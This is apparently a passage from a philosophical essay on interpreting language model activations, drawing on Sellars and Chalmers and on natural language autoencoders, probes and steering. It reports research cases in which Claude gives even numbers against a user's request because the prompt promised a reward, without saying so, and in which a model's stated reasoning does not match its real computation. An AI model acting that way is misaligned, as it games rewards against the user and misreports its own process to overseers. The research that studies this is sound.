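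Maps of real places would be different, because the places exist. Millière and Buckner say it is controversial whether ordinary language models use such correspondences with the real world. Recovering Chicago's latitude from an activation with a probe wouldn't be enough to show that they do. We would also have to change the encoded latitude and see whether the model then sent travellers from Urbana to Chicago in the wrong direction.

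### Activations turned into sentences

A label for a feature is usually a word or two long, but expressing a thought normally takes a sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the logit lens, an early way to get words directly out of an activation. This method applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to show which next word already has the highest probability there. Newer methods train one language model to describe the activations of another.

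Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model they want to study. One turns an activation, *h*, into a short passage of text. The other sees only the passage and tries to reconstruct the activation, producing *ĥ*. Training rewards them for making *ĥ* close to *h*. If *h̄* is the average activation, their score is

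1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Theirs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies could have developed a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the passages and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse. The passages therefore seem to specify activations mainly by what their words mean and not by how they are spelt, as a sample does in dot quotation.

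The researchers also edited some passages to test whether the descriptions were related to the model's behavior. In one test, they told Claude Opus 4.6 in the prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user then asked for an odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the passages describing Claude's activation, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the original activation. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. Because the edit added no odd numbers to the passage, it probably changed how the model represented its situation rather than just promoting a particular answer. A similar attempt to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

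The passages also contain many false details. For example, when the model was reading about Korean historical records, one passage referred to a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general subject were true more often than claims about names or quotations. A careful researcher might therefore classify an activation as about Korean history without classifying it as about a particular king.

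Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, measured how much of a short text they could recover from the activation at its end. One model reconstructed the text, and a second model used only the reconstruction to answer questions about the text's gist and details. They separated the two steps because a model that answers questions directly from an activation may fill gaps with its own knowledge. Their best version scored about 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.52 for the best earlier method on the same model.

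A good reconstruction of the text mainly shows what prompted the state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to learn more, using models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. Models with different secrets read the same text, and the descriptions of their activations included the right secret at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. The shared text can't explain why the descriptions included different secrets.

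In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing published tests that come closer to examining a role (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*). They applied the method to Qwen3-8B, an open model, while it read essays by people with nine different native languages. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen identified the writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. So its activations contained information that it couldn't use when asked. If such a state helps Qwen predict a Korean writer's next word but not answer a question about the writer, we might call it a •this writer is Korean• only for prediction.

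They also tested whether a description of Qwen's activation could reveal what Qwen would have done in different circumstances. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each right answer, followed by one with the square next to a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the mistake. They then asked another model to work out from the description whether the square had been responsible. That model's performance improved early in training and then levelled off, and changes that helped with most other tests didn't help with this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do if things were different.

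That would not have surprised Sellars. A role depends on what would happen in other circumstances, which depends on the whole network. One list of numbers, however well we describe it, is not enough to determine its role, just as a strip cut from the robot's tape would not be.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better description. As training continued, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions of how Qwen solved mathematical problems became less useful. Rewarding true claims near the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague and hedged.

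### From a •p• state to a belief

Chalmers thinks we need to know more than which concepts are active in a model. If it has active features for "kill" and "humans", it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the whole sentence isn't enough either, because a model that represents a war as having begun may believe that it has, want it to, or be supposing that it has in order to work out what would follow. Philosophers call believing, wanting and supposing propositional attitudes, and Chalmers wants researchers to develop "thought logging", which would list a system's attitudes as they change. In his chess example, a system has the goal of winning, judges with a probability of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, and so adopts the goal of making that move.

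The idea goes back to a 1974 article in which the American philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out what Karl believed and wanted. Lewis proposed specifying each belief with a sentence in our language or Karl's. Chalmers describes a belief as an attitude to a proposition, which sounds like a relation between the believer and the proposition, but a Sellarsian could keep the same log and treat its sentences as samples.

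No current method can produce such a log. A probe usually tests for one proposition at a time, and researchers need examples in which they already know whether it is true. Sparse autoencoders find concepts without researchers specifying them in advance, but a list containing "Greg", "Maria", "Italy" and "Japan" doesn't show who lives where. Researchers have had some success identifying these pairings by finding a component that the activations for a person and a country share when the text connects them.

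Models can also write out their reasoning, but the text may not describe how they reached the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculation and found that one set of features had estimated the sum while another had computed its last digit.

Another experiment that Chalmers discusses shows how a state can play part of the role of a sentence without being a belief. Researchers altered a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Its output for people who wanted to see the tower then included advice to fly to Rome. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". For some purposes we could say that the model had acquired a •the Eiffel Tower is in Rome• state. It would be misleading to add that it believed the tower was in Rome, since we would expect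 someone with that belief to complete both sentences accordingly.

Chalmers thinks belief and desire are probably defined in part by how they work together, so that a system does what it believes will bring about what it wants. Millière and Buckner report a stricter set of conditions from Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein. A belief-like state should generally be accurate, be consistent with other such states, and guide what the model does, and the same method should detect such states whatever their subject. Levinstein and Herrmann found that existing truth probes trained on a set of statements did worse than chance on their negations, so the probes had probably picked up something other than truth.

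Chalmers allows for "generalized propositional attitudes", which fall short of full belief and don't require a mind. He says that even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. We can use "It is 60 degrees" to classify a state of the thermostat if we make clear that we mean only what causes the state and how it affects the heating. The thermostat can't infer that the whole room is below 70 degrees, or wonder whether its sensor is broken. Saying without qualification that it believes it is 60 degrees would suggest that it could do such things.

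### Whether the content is only in the interpreter

Interventions let us test particular labels in a way that Sellars could only imagine. These tests bear on the old worry about who does the classifying. We choose a label's words to suit our purposes, so the content may seem to be in us and not in the model. In one experiment, researchers replaced the features they had labelled as smallness with features for heat, and the model wrote the opposite of "hot", in English as well as in French. Their label gave reason to expect this result, whereas "French vocabulary" would not have, and a different result could have proved their label wrong.

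A harder version of the objection is that researchers choose what they label as well as the label. Another autoencoder might divide the same activity into different features, and Lindsey and colleagues admit that their notion of a feature is still fuzzy, so perhaps no single state in Claude is a •small•. But the researchers changed the model's activity itself, and the effect on its answers does not depend on how anyone groups that activity. We can still say what two features do together, even if we sometimes have no good answer to whether they are one state or two.

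Some content also can't be determined from a model's internal activity, even though it doesn't depend on an interpreter. Chalmers recalls Hilary Putnam's story of a planet where a liquid called "water" looks and behaves like ours but has a different chemical composition. Two identical models, one trained here and one there, could have the same activations while their word "water" referred to different liquids. Chalmers suggests that we could include facts about a model's surroundings in our interpretation or use a description such as "the clear liquid around here". A Sellarsian can do much the same. The two states are alike in what they lead the models to infer, but we have to mention the liquid to say what each one refers to.

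So we supply the words and decide how much of a role has to match. Choosing between two labels is only a matter of convenience if they lead us to expect exactly the same things, as "small" and "little" nearly do. Otherwise, testing the model can show that one of them is wrong.

### A feature for sadness

One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is labeled "sadness". Even if further tests showed that it was a •sadness•, that wouldn't show that Claude was ever sad. A doctor can think about a patient's sadness without feeling sad, and the courtier can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy.

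Sellars distinguishes thoughts from sensations, and on his account the "of" in "a sensation of red" doesn't classify a sensation by comparing it with a word. A model with a camera may have a state that is prompted by red things, leads to "coloured" and helps the model pick the ripe tomato. This would be good evidence that the model has a •red•, but not that it has a sensation of red.

Researchers could look in the model's activations for the pattern of resemblances that Jones attributed to sensations of colour, in which orange falls between red and yellow. But a paint manufacturer's database can arrange its entries the same way, and nobody thinks it sees colours. The pattern may be necessary but not sufficient for sensations of colour.

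Chalmers also treats consciousness as a separate problem. He thinks logging a system's conscious states would be harder than logging its thoughts, because we would probably also need a scientific theory of how physical or computational states give rise to experience. Without one, we could have an accurate record of every •pain• thought in a model and still not know whether the model had ever felt pain.
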